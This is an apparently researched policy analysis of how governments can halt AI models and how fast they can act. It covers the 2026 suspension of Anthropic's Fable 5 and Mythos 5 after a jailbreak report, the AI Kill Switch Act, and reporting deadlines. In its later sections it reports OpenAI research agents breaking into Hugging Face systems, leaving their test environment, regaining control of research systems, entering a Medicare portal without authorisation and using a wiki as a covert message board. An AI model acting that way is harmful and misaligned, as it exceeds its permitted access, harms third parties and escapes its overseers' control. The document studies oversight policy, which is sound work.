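Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials about Fable. Nolan (2026) writes that Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold. At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

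Accounts differ on how much time the government gave Anthropic on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to pull the model. Digital Today, citing Politico, writes that officials gave the company 24 hours to take both models down voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes.

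The 90 minutes therefore seem to belong to an oral demand that came before the written order, because they would have run out at 2.30 p.m. and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. The letter took effect immediately. One user told Breaking Defense (2026) that he was using the model at five o'clock and found it offline at eight, while Axios reports that users had lost access by about ten. On either account, the models were offline about a day after Amazon's warning and within five hours of the letter.

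### How a limit on foreigners became a full withdrawal

The letter required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. It did not require the company to switch the models off, and American customers could lawfully have continued to use both.

Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not tell which customers were American. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An internet address can indicate a user's location but not their nationality. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

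The wider effect can hardly have surprised the government, since officials had spent the day asking Anthropic to take Fable down altogether. But with a few days' notice, Anthropic might have been able to verify American organisations and keep them connected. The government allowed a similar arrangement two weeks later.

The directive also shows that a national order can affect people in other countries. The American letter cut off customers in Europe and Asia who had no say in it, whereas a recall by the European Commission would cover only the EU market.

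### What the government feared, and what Anthropic disputed

The government cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards against malicious use, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Nolan adds that officials were reportedly worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

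Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* made much the same complaint. Accounts also differ on how long it took to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A source close to the company told Fox Business that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, while Politico reported that Amodei took the call after about 75 minutes.

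According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also said that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. That is a weak legal ground because the order sets up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government new models before release, and Perez notes that it expressly declines to authorise mandatory preclearance. A company's attitude may help officials judge whether it will fix a fault promptly, but not how dangerous the fault is.

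Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. In a statement that evening, it said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass, and that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

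Anthropic later tested these claims and reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement. Every other model Anthropic tried, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

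This evidence is fairly persuasive, but it comes from the company that wanted its product back. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, gave it some outside support. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. But Anthropic had given her the report, and she could not assess any intelligence the government had not disclosed.

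The government has a reasonable argument for caution. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If a small bypass had been the first sign of a larger one, a week's delay could have caused serious harm. That argument supports pausing Fable, whose safeguards were in question, but it does not explain the order against Mythos, a model released to vetted partners with fewer safeguards to bypass. Worries about Chinese access might explain that order, but the government has not published its assessment.

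Some observers suspected that the order had another motive. In February, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Shanahan, a retired general, told Breaking Defense that even if the jailbreak was a legitimate concern, the order "smacks of an ongoing vendetta". Detailed public reasons for the order would have made that suspicion easier to confirm or dismiss.

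### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one "unprecedented" because earlier letters concerned specific buyers.

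The letter relied on two provisions. The first, in the export regulations, concerns military intelligence uses by people and organisations from a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. It is an odd basis for shutting out civilian users in countries such as Norway, and the letter did not say which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

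Even if the models are controlled technology, a user may not be receiving an export. Under the regulations, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a person who queries Fable receives an answer, not the model's weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay says calling that a release is "a considerable stretch" and notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

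Commerce could reply that a model's answers can give away the technology. In a process called distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering software. Engineers can, with much work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make providing a model's answers an export.

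Legion Legaltech made similar arguments in a lawsuit on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never have to rule. Anthropic chose to obey the directive and negotiate. The title of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* suggests that fear of prosecution was one reason. Anthropic also depended on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it other reasons.

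According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. An ordinary licence application also goes to the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

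### The staged return

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July after an absence of nearly three weeks.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests, which Fable then passes to an older model, so the product is still less useful to customers.

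Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government withdrew the controls because of an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would end up in the wrong hands. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials.

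Perez admires the return because it was gradual and depended on evidence, features that most laws on stopping AI neglect. Starting with vetted organisations was sensible, since they posed less risk than the general public. But the conditions were not published, so another developer cannot tell what it would have to fix, or whether fixing it would be enough without the other promises.

The emergency letter has given officials leverage over companies that never received one. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would need to go through the administration, and a person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Later that month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary framework.

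### Earlier orders against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Cruise

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, halted ChatGPT in 2023 under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). On 20 March, a software bug had exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. On 30 March, the authority's president used an urgency rule to issue an order alone, without hearing OpenAI first. The order temporarily barred the company from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Besides the bug, the reasons included the lack of a clear legal basis for training on personal data and the lack of any check on users' ages.

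OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. As with Fable, the order did not mention a shutdown, but the company had no practical way to run the service without violating the order.

Unlike the Commerce Department, the Garante then published a list of conditions, so both OpenAI and its competitors could see what OpenAI had to do. The list came out on 11 April, and most of the conditions were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, and ask users their age. The service returned on 28 April, while the authority's investigation continued.

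The same authority moved faster against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, but with less effect. On 28 January it asked the company how it used personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found this answer wholly inadequate and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but Italians evidently kept using the chatbot, because in June 2025 the country's competition authority opened its own investigation into whether DeepSeek warned them properly about false answers.

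On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test cars without a driver. It found that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. On 2 October, a car had struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The department said that Cruise had first shown it video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

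| Order | Trigger | Legal basis | Trigger to order | What stopped | Conditions for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Data leak | GDPR, Article 58 | 10 days | ChatGPT in Italy | Published list |
| Cruise, California, 2023 | Injury to a pedestrian | State rules on driverless permits | 22 days | Cars without a safety driver | Steps given to Cruise; department had to be satisfied |
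| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Inadequate answers about personal data | GDPR, Article 58 | 2 days from the first questions | Downloads, but not all use | None published |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | Report of a jailbreak | Export control rules | About a day | Both models, for everyone | None published |

The times in the table are not directly comparable. DeepSeek's starts when the authority began asking questions, while Cruise's starts with an injury whose full circumstances the department learned only later. The table also includes only famous cases in which an authority acted, so it does not show how often officials learned of a danger and did nothing.

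Of the four orders, the one against Cruise fit the problem best. The department suspended the company's driverless permits but left its permit to test with a safety driver, so engineers could keep working on the fault with someone ready to brake. This was possible because California issued separate permits for each activity. Cruise never resumed driverless rides in the state, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

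### Powers to halt a running service in Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea, Vietnam and China have laws that apply directly to AI services already in use, so officials there may not have to argue that a chatbot's answer is an export.

| Provision | Trigger | What officials can require | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Urgent danger to life or body | Emergency shutdown, by request | None widely reported |
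| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 40 | Breach of the Act, found after an investigation | An end to the breach, or its correction | None widely reported |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Serious incident | Suspension, recall or reassessment | None widely reported |
| China, Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, Article 21 | Serious breach, or refusal to correct one | Suspension of the service | A writing website's text generator, for 15 days in 2024 |

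Korea's emergency shutdown provision comes closest to a general power to stop a dangerous system. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer or service provider to shut a system down, and the company must comply unless it has a justifiable reason to refuse. The article requires an urgent danger, but not a breach of the law or an injury that has already happened. If the hospital's purchasing agent were cancelling dialysis orders in Seoul, the health ministry could ask the software firm to shut it down the same day. An EU official would first have to find a breach or defend a contestable reading of the Market Surveillance Regulation.

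Corrective orders under Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, are slower because they follow an investigation. The maximum fine for ignoring one is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small sum for a large company.

Korea's best-known halt of an AI service came in February 2025, when the country's privacy regulator recommended that DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app while the company fixed its handling of personal data. The halt used neither provision. DeepSeek agreed to the suspension, and the app returned to Korean stores in late April. People who had already installed the app could keep using it during the suspension.

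Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 12 puts a duty on developers and providers, and also lets the authorities require suspension, recall or a new assessment after a serious incident. Serious incidents include events that cause or threaten significant damage, so an official could act on a near miss, which the EU's definition excludes.

Chinese officials normally warn a provider and give it time to correct a breach. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses, or without this step if the breach is serious. In 2024, the internet regulator in Nanchuan, a district of the city of Chongqing, found that an AI writing website had produced prohibited content and made it turn off its text generator for 15 days. The order was narrow and had an end date, although its purpose was to control what the website wrote. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland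 China, so they may not apply to an agent sold only to hospitals. Article 20 lets the national regulator arrange for technical measures against services based abroad, which in practice can mean blocking them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US Congress would give the federal government an express power to halt a model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would apply to AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that offer them to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them.

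In the draft of 13 July that Lieu's office published, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require these companies to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from processing requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

Most companies that run their models on their own computers can already do much of this, as Anthropic showed in June. The third ability is the most useful for limiting harm to other customers. Under the draft, the government would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

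The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order through the federal cybersecurity agency after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the company would carry out the order and that the government would get no access to the company's servers. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

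Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
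- loss of control, which includes a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The last category has no minimum level of harm, so on a literal reading it might cover an agent that ordered live fish for an office vending machine. Any order would have to be proportionate, which should prevent a national shutdown in such a case. But the secretary would decide what is proportionate first, and a court would review that decision later.

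The power is also too narrow, because the secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, not on a credible warning that one was about to happen. The June directive would probably not have met this requirement. A researcher who tricks a model into describing a software flaw has not caused deaths, and the model has not hidden anything from its monitors or resisted a shutdown. If Congress passed the bill, officials who wanted to act on another jailbreak report would still be tempted to use export controls.

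The bill may not cover the Hugging Face break-in either, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped onto the internet. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still in a structured test, a term the draft does not define. Lieu has cited unauthorised hacks of other companies as the reason to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He could bring hacks like this one within the bill by stating that the exclusion ends when a system leaves its test environment.

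The draft improves on the June letter procedurally. A company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records and tell users what the order means for them, and the secretary would have to explain the decision to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the request would not pause the order. An answer would be due within five days, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The draft does not say when an order expires or what a company must prove to resume service.

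Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, doubts that the bill would work. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions. The June directive is evidence against this claim when officials know which model to stop and who runs it, but the claim is more plausible when they don't, as in the first days after the Hugging Face break-in. Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the official standard and then stop competing to exceed it. That could happen, but the bill mainly requires companies to be able to stop a model, and gives them no obvious reason to weaken their other safeguards.

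*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) raises a more basic objection to kill switch proposals, which is that it remains dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The draft partly answers this by naming an official and listing the triggers, but it largely leaves the secretary to decide how much an order would turn off.

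As of early December 2026, there seems to be no record of a committee vote on the bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The price of speed

Neither the Garante nor the Commerce Department formally heard the company before acting, which saved at least the 10 working days that EU product law normally allows for a reply. Each also dealt with a single company that could stop the service itself, so nobody had to find hundreds of customers or persuade other countries to agree. California's task with Cruise was even simpler, because driving without a permit is illegal even if the company disputes the evidence.

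Control of a licence or a border matters only if the company has something to lose by ignoring it. Anthropic is an American company with federal contracts, and OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian customers. DeepSeek had little in Italy for the authorities to seize, and the order against it achieved less. An anonymous operator running a downloaded model would have even less to lose.

A short investigation also leaves officials less able to explain their order. The Commerce Department explained so little that Anthropic had to guess what to fix. Keeping a jailbreak from the public makes sense when criminals could learn it, but that doesn't justify keeping it from the developer. Officials could have given Anthropic the evidence with the letter and published a summary once the vulnerability was fixed. The company would probably have started on the new classifier sooner, and the public would have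 had some way to judge whether the danger was real.

Excessive breadth has a different cause. The Garante had power over personal data and Commerce over foreign access, so each ordered what its law allowed, and in each case the company had to shut down far more than the order named. Neither law required officials to ask beforehand how compliance would affect the service. Commerce was already talking to Anthropic by phone and would have learned, had it asked the company's engineers, that they could not sort users by nationality.

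Requiring a hearing before an order takes effect is the wrong remedy when people are in immediate danger, because the harm continues while lawyers prepare their arguments. An automatic end date would not delay the order. If the June letter had expired after seven days unless Commerce renewed it with written reasons, Anthropic would have lost its models just as quickly on the Friday night, but officials would have had to justify the order by 19 June to keep it in force.

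## How long each route takes from first harm to a stop

In June 2026, the US government got two of Anthropic's models switched off about a day after hearing of a problem. It had reportedly first given the company 90 minutes to act voluntarily. Officials knew from the start which models they wanted stopped and who ran them. When an agent is causing harm and nobody knows whose it is, officials have to find out before they can order anything.

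The time from first harm to a stop divides into five intervals:

| Interval | Ends when | Time limit in the EU and US laws |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | None |
| Tracing | Someone works out who runs the agent | None |
| Reporting | An authority receives a report | From 24 hours to 15 days, usually counted from when the company learns of the incident |
| Decision | An authority issues an order | None for a national authority's evaluation in the EU; the hearing adds at least 10 working days unless the case is urgent |
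| Execution | The system has stopped | Up to 15 working days under a national order in the EU |

The intervals can overlap or be skipped. A victim can call the police before anyone has traced the attack, and a company can stop its own agent without waiting for an order.

Legislators have mostly set time limits for the intervals after a company notices a problem. A deadline for noticing it would be of little use, because a company cannot act on a problem it does not know about. Legislators can require monitoring instead, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, but that duty sets no deadline for detecting a problem. Slow detection also delays every later step.

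### Eleven days in July

The main dates of the Hugging Face break-in come from the technical report by OpenAI:

- 11 to 13 July: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it.
- 19 July: A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face.
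- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its role publicly.
- 26 August: OpenAI publishes its full report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research publish theirs.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that Hugging Face's security team and AI agents "detected and stopped" the intrusion, an account that is more credible because it doesn't flatter OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on about 11 July. That was quick, but the attacking agents still had time to do a lot. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

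Tracing the agents took longer than stopping them. Perez says it took four days, counting from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July. It took seven days from the end of the intrusion and nine from the beginning. On 17 July, OpenAI still did not know that the agents were its own, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

By then, Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The police therefore had a report at least four days before anyone could tell them who was responsible. During those days, even an authority with the power to shut down any AI system would not have known where to send the order.

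OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity by agents in the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, a second alert led investigators to a serious compromise of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline and added protections, but resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the intrusion began. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Keeping the tests switched off after 5 July would probably have prevented the intrusion.

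OpenAI also took time to stop its models once it knew what they had done. It ended the tests on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reportedly shut down everything that used the family of research models mainly responsible. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family. Although OpenAI owned the models and the computers they ran on, it took nine days to find the last version. An authority that orders a model shut down should therefore ask for a list of its copies as well as confirmation that the company has complied.

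METR and Redwood could not check most of this chronology. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report therefore covers the attack but not the following week, when OpenAI was slow to recognise the agents as its own.

### The legal deadlines laid over the same dates

This hypothetical comparison applies every deadline to OpenAI from Monday 20 July, when the company identified its agents. It is hypothetical because California says its law did not require a report, and national authorities in the EU have no power over general-purpose models or most internal tests. The European Commission gained its own powers over such models only on 2 August.

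The 72-hour reporting limit comes from New York's bill as passed in 2025, the five-day limit from the EU's Code of Practice, and the 15-day limit from California's SB 53. The counts of working days below exclude weekends but not public holidays.

| Step | Calculation | Date | Days after the intrusion ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report within 72 hours | 20 July + 3 days | 23 July | 10 |
| Report within 5 days | 20 July + 5 days | 25 July | 12 |
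| Report within 15 days | 20 July + 15 days | 4 August | 22 |
| National order, urgent procedure | Order on 20 July + 2 days to comply | 22 July | 9 |
| National order, ordinary procedure | 10 working days to 3 August; order on 4 August; 15 working days to comply | 25 August | 43 |
| Report after 15 days, then the ordinary procedure | Report on 4 August; 10 working days to 18 August; order on 19 August; 15 working days to comply | 9 September | 58 |

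The ordinary procedure takes 36 days because its two periods run in sequence. The authority has to hear the company before it issues the order, and the time to comply starts only when the company receives the order. The 36 days include no time for the authority's evaluation, so if it needed a month to establish a breach, the total would be a month longer. The authority could perhaps save some time by hearing the company during the evaluation, but the company can't properly answer a case until the authority has set it out.

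The hearing period must be at least ten working days, but the correction period can be shorter than its maximum of 15. An authority in a hurry could hold the full hearing, issue its order on 4 August and demand compliance by 6 August. This would save almost three weeks and still let the company respond first.

If the authority learns of the incident only from the company's report, the reporting period comes first, and the deadline for compliance moves to 9 September. For a high-risk system, the authority's seven days to act on the report would end on 11 August, a week before the ordinary hearing. If it decided on an order, it could apparently meet the seven-day deadline only by treating the case as urgent.

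The authority would have had to find a breach first, even under the urgent procedure, which skips the prior hearing. On 20 July, OpenAI had only begun to understand what had happened, so an authority would have found it hard to prove a breach. The full public account came 37 days later. An authority following the ordinary timetable would have expected OpenAI to comply by 25 August, the day before that account appeared. It could have demanded documents much earlier, but it would still have had to understand them.

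OpenAI notified the Commission sooner than any of these reporting deadlines required, but a week after Hugging Face had ended the attack. TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI* reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic both told them about their incidents before going public. For OpenAI, that would mean within about a day of identifying its agents. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that a spokesman confirmed on 23 July that the Commission had received OpenAI's notification.

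The Commission's own decision has taken much longer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office judged that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. The commissioner responsible described such requests in a speech on 14 October, 86 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. No deadline required the Commission to move faster. The matter was less urgent because the attack was over, but the Commission had only the companies' statements to assure it that another would not follow.

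### Twelve weeks to report the Medicare breach

OpenAI took far longer to report a smaller incident in Australia. On 18 June, one of its agents gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found evidence of access only to aggregate health statistics and internal file names, not to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

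Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show what happened next. In Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the timeline begins between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States. In Australian dates, the case unfolded as follows:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
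| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of the breach | 92 |
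| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

The breach went undetected for 54 of the 83 days before OpenAI's email. OpenAI found it only because an attack on a different victim, Hugging Face, had prompted the company to review billions of past agent runs. The government's systems also missed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

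The other 29 days passed after OpenAI knew. If the three reporting limits had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15, 17 or 27 August. Under the 72-hour limit, Canberra would have known 26 days earlier, which would have helped because the vulnerability remained open to anyone else who found it. But that report would still have come 57 days after the agent took the files.

A deadline for sending a report also doesn't ensure that the right person reads it. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, and the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The weekend added to the delay, and the warning took nine days in all to reach the people who coordinate the government's response to cyberattacks. If an authority had been required to act within seven days of receiving the report, its deadline would have passed on 17 September, two days before those people heard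 about it. A staffed emergency contact, with a duty to acknowledge each report, might have saved most of a week at little cost.

### What a faster report could have changed

In both cases, the harm was over before the company sent any report. Even if OpenAI had notified regulators as soon as it identified its agents on 20 July, the report would have come a week after the intrusion ended. In the Medicare case, an immediate report on 12 August would have been almost eight weeks late. Shorter reporting deadlines alone would therefore not have stopped either incident.

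A duty to report near misses could have required a report before the break-in, depending on the deadline. Suppose a law had required OpenAI to report the compromise it found on 5 July, even though nobody outside the company had suffered harm. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July and a five-day deadline on 10 July, both before the break-in. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, after it.

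The authority would then have had between one and three days to recognise a danger that OpenAI had not fully recognised. According to the company's report, the leaders handling incidents did not yet realise how significant the agents' communication with one another was. A report written on 8 July might have described a security flaw that OpenAI had already fixed. An official reading it would have needed unusual foresight, or some expertise in AI agents, to demand that the tests stay off. The authority could still have asked why OpenAI had resumed them after two days, and what would make it stop them again.

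Some harmful activity lasts long enough for an order to end it. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) describes research which found that 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used a wiki for developers as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. They made 14,666 edits, and some tried to exploit security flaws in the site. If the wiki's owners had complained on the first day to an authority with power over the agents, the ordinary procedure would have required OpenAI to comply by about 16 June, again assuming an instant evaluation. The order could then have prevented more than two weeks of the activity. Tracing the agents would have been easy because they gave OpenAI's name, so the time needed to stop them would have depended on how quickly the activity was detected.

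The hospital's purchasing agent is closer to the wiki case than to the other two, because it could keep cancelling dialysis orders for weeks. The hospital also knows which agent it is using and who sells it. An urgent order to stop the agent might therefore arrive in time to protect some patients, although the hospital could revoke the agent's access on the first afternoon.

Reporting deadlines are also less useful when the law is unclear about what a company must report. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software library RubyGems but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty to report applies. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to three would not speed up a report that a company believes it does not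 have to make.

### Stopping the same model from doing it again

Defenders of these powers can reply that an order still has value after the harm is over, because it can keep the same model from attacking someone else. Product recalls normally work this way. Recalling a faulty toaster after it has caused one fire may prevent another.

The July dates partly support this reply. For a week after Hugging Face ended the intrusion, OpenAI had not connected its models with the attack, and they remained available to its researchers. Another company could have been attacked next. An order during that week would have been valuable, but nobody yet knew who should receive it. From 20 July, OpenAI was shutting the models down. An urgent order with a deadline of 22 July might have sped up the shutdown by a few days. The ordinary procedure would have ended almost five weeks after most of the shutdown was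 done.

An order would matter much more against a company that disputes its responsibility or wants to keep testing, because it may not act so willingly. An order could also prevent a cooperative company from restarting too soon, as OpenAI did on 7 July. OpenAI now sets its own conditions for turning affected models back on. An order could make those conditions binding and let an outsider check them.

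The weaker part of the reply is the assumption that the next incident will involve the same model. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain control of part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says this second model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. An order naming only the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack would have left the second model running.

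The model was also only part of the danger, because OpenAI ran the July tests without the safeguards it uses in its products. It later measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and the figure applies to one test. But if it is even roughly right, withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that took part in the attack, would have harmed its customers a great deal and removed little of the risk. An order to suspend tests without safeguards would have been narrower and more useful, if the law allowed it. It would also have covered the agent in the Medicare case, which Information Age describes as an internal one without the usual safeguards.

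Such an order could have protected Hugging Face only if someone had noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. Suppose OpenAI had discovered the breach on Friday 19 June and reported it within 72 hours, on Monday 22 June. Under the ordinary EU timetable, the hearing would have ended on 6 July. An order issued the next day could have given OpenAI until 28 July to comply, more than two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Under the urgent procedure, an authority that took two weeks to evaluate the case could have ordered OpenAI on 6 July to suspend the tests by 8 July, three days before the intrusion began.
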